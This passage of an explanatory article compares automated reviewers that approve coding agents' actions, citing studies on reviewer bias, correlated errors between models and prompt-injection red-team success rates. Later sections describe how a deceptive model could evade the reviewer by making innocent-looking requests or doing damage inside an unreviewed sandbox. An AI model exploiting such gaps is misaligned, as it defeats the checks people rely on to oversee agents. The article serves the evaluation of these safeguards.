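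These figures are better evidence about the design of auto mode than about the product people use, because Wu, Chen and colleagues ran it with a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer. They also extended the benchmark to test the kind of problem Caper solves. On a broader set of 682 tasks from other researchers, the gap was smaller, with harm in 14.8 percent of tasks under auto mode and 6.7 percent under Caper. Caper took about three seconds per approval, roughly as long as the same reviewer without the report. But the isolated copy has no network access, so the method can't show what happens when a command emails a customer or changes a database on another machine.

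### Does the reviewer share the agent's blind spots?

A reviewer is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the agent, which is a good reason to keep the two separate. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions. Models were more lenient towards an action they had just taken in the same conversation than towards the same action shown in a new one. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, so a new conversation removes much of the bias even if the same model does both jobs. Both companies' reviewers run separately from the agent.

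Separate models can still go wrong in the same places. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. An obvious remedy is to have one company's model review another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this could help. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

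*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two models each accepted 10 percent of false claims and their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same 1 percent of false claims. The researchers measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, which raises that shared rate to 4.2 percent, and 0.26 between models of different families, which raises it to 3.3 percent. Two models of the same family would also have a shared rate of 3.3 percent if each accepted only 8 percent of false claims. In the researchers' data on 15 models, mixing families barely changed the rate of shared errors, which fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent by one method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent by another.

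Those models judged simple true or false statements, so the numbers may not apply to commands. The formula still suggests that a reviewer's accuracy matters more than who made the reviewer. It also gives a reason to trust the test on 52 real actions more than the test on planted commands, since only the real actions came from an agent that had already misjudged them.

An automated reviewer that stops dangerous actions may still miss bad work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked coding agents whether finished code was correct, and the agents were right 53 percent of the time.

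### Attacks and hidden intentions

Anthropic and OpenAI benefit when their agents run longer without stopping, and they chose most of the tests that make their reviewers look good. But Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The second round included some attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known cases.

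Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against each model it tested. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against the latest Claude models in bypass mode, which has no reviewer, so it is hard to tell from this test how much auto mode adds. The effect of OpenAI's safeguards is clearer. In Full Access mode, 19.03 percent of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic commissioned and published this comparison, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

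A model that deliberately hides its intentions is a harder problem. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against such a model, which could make requests that look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. Anthropic argues that auto mode would still catch a deceptive model if the action itself broke a rule. If each action looks innocent, the company would have to find the problem in the model's written reasoning, which the reviewer doesn't receive. A person at an approval prompt would do no better, since they would see the same innocent-looking request.

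### When Anthropic still wants a person

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and states in its current documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Its own testers caught few dangerous commands, but they were answering a stream of prompts in the middle of other work. A developer who turns off auto mode to change the live shop's database has chosen to pay attention, expects danger and sees only a few requests. No one has measured how well people check under those conditions.

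Some customers divide the work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro who usually runs three or four auto mode sessions at once but approves each step himself when Claude reviews other people's code for him. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, in their settings, so stopping those commands doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgment or their own attention.
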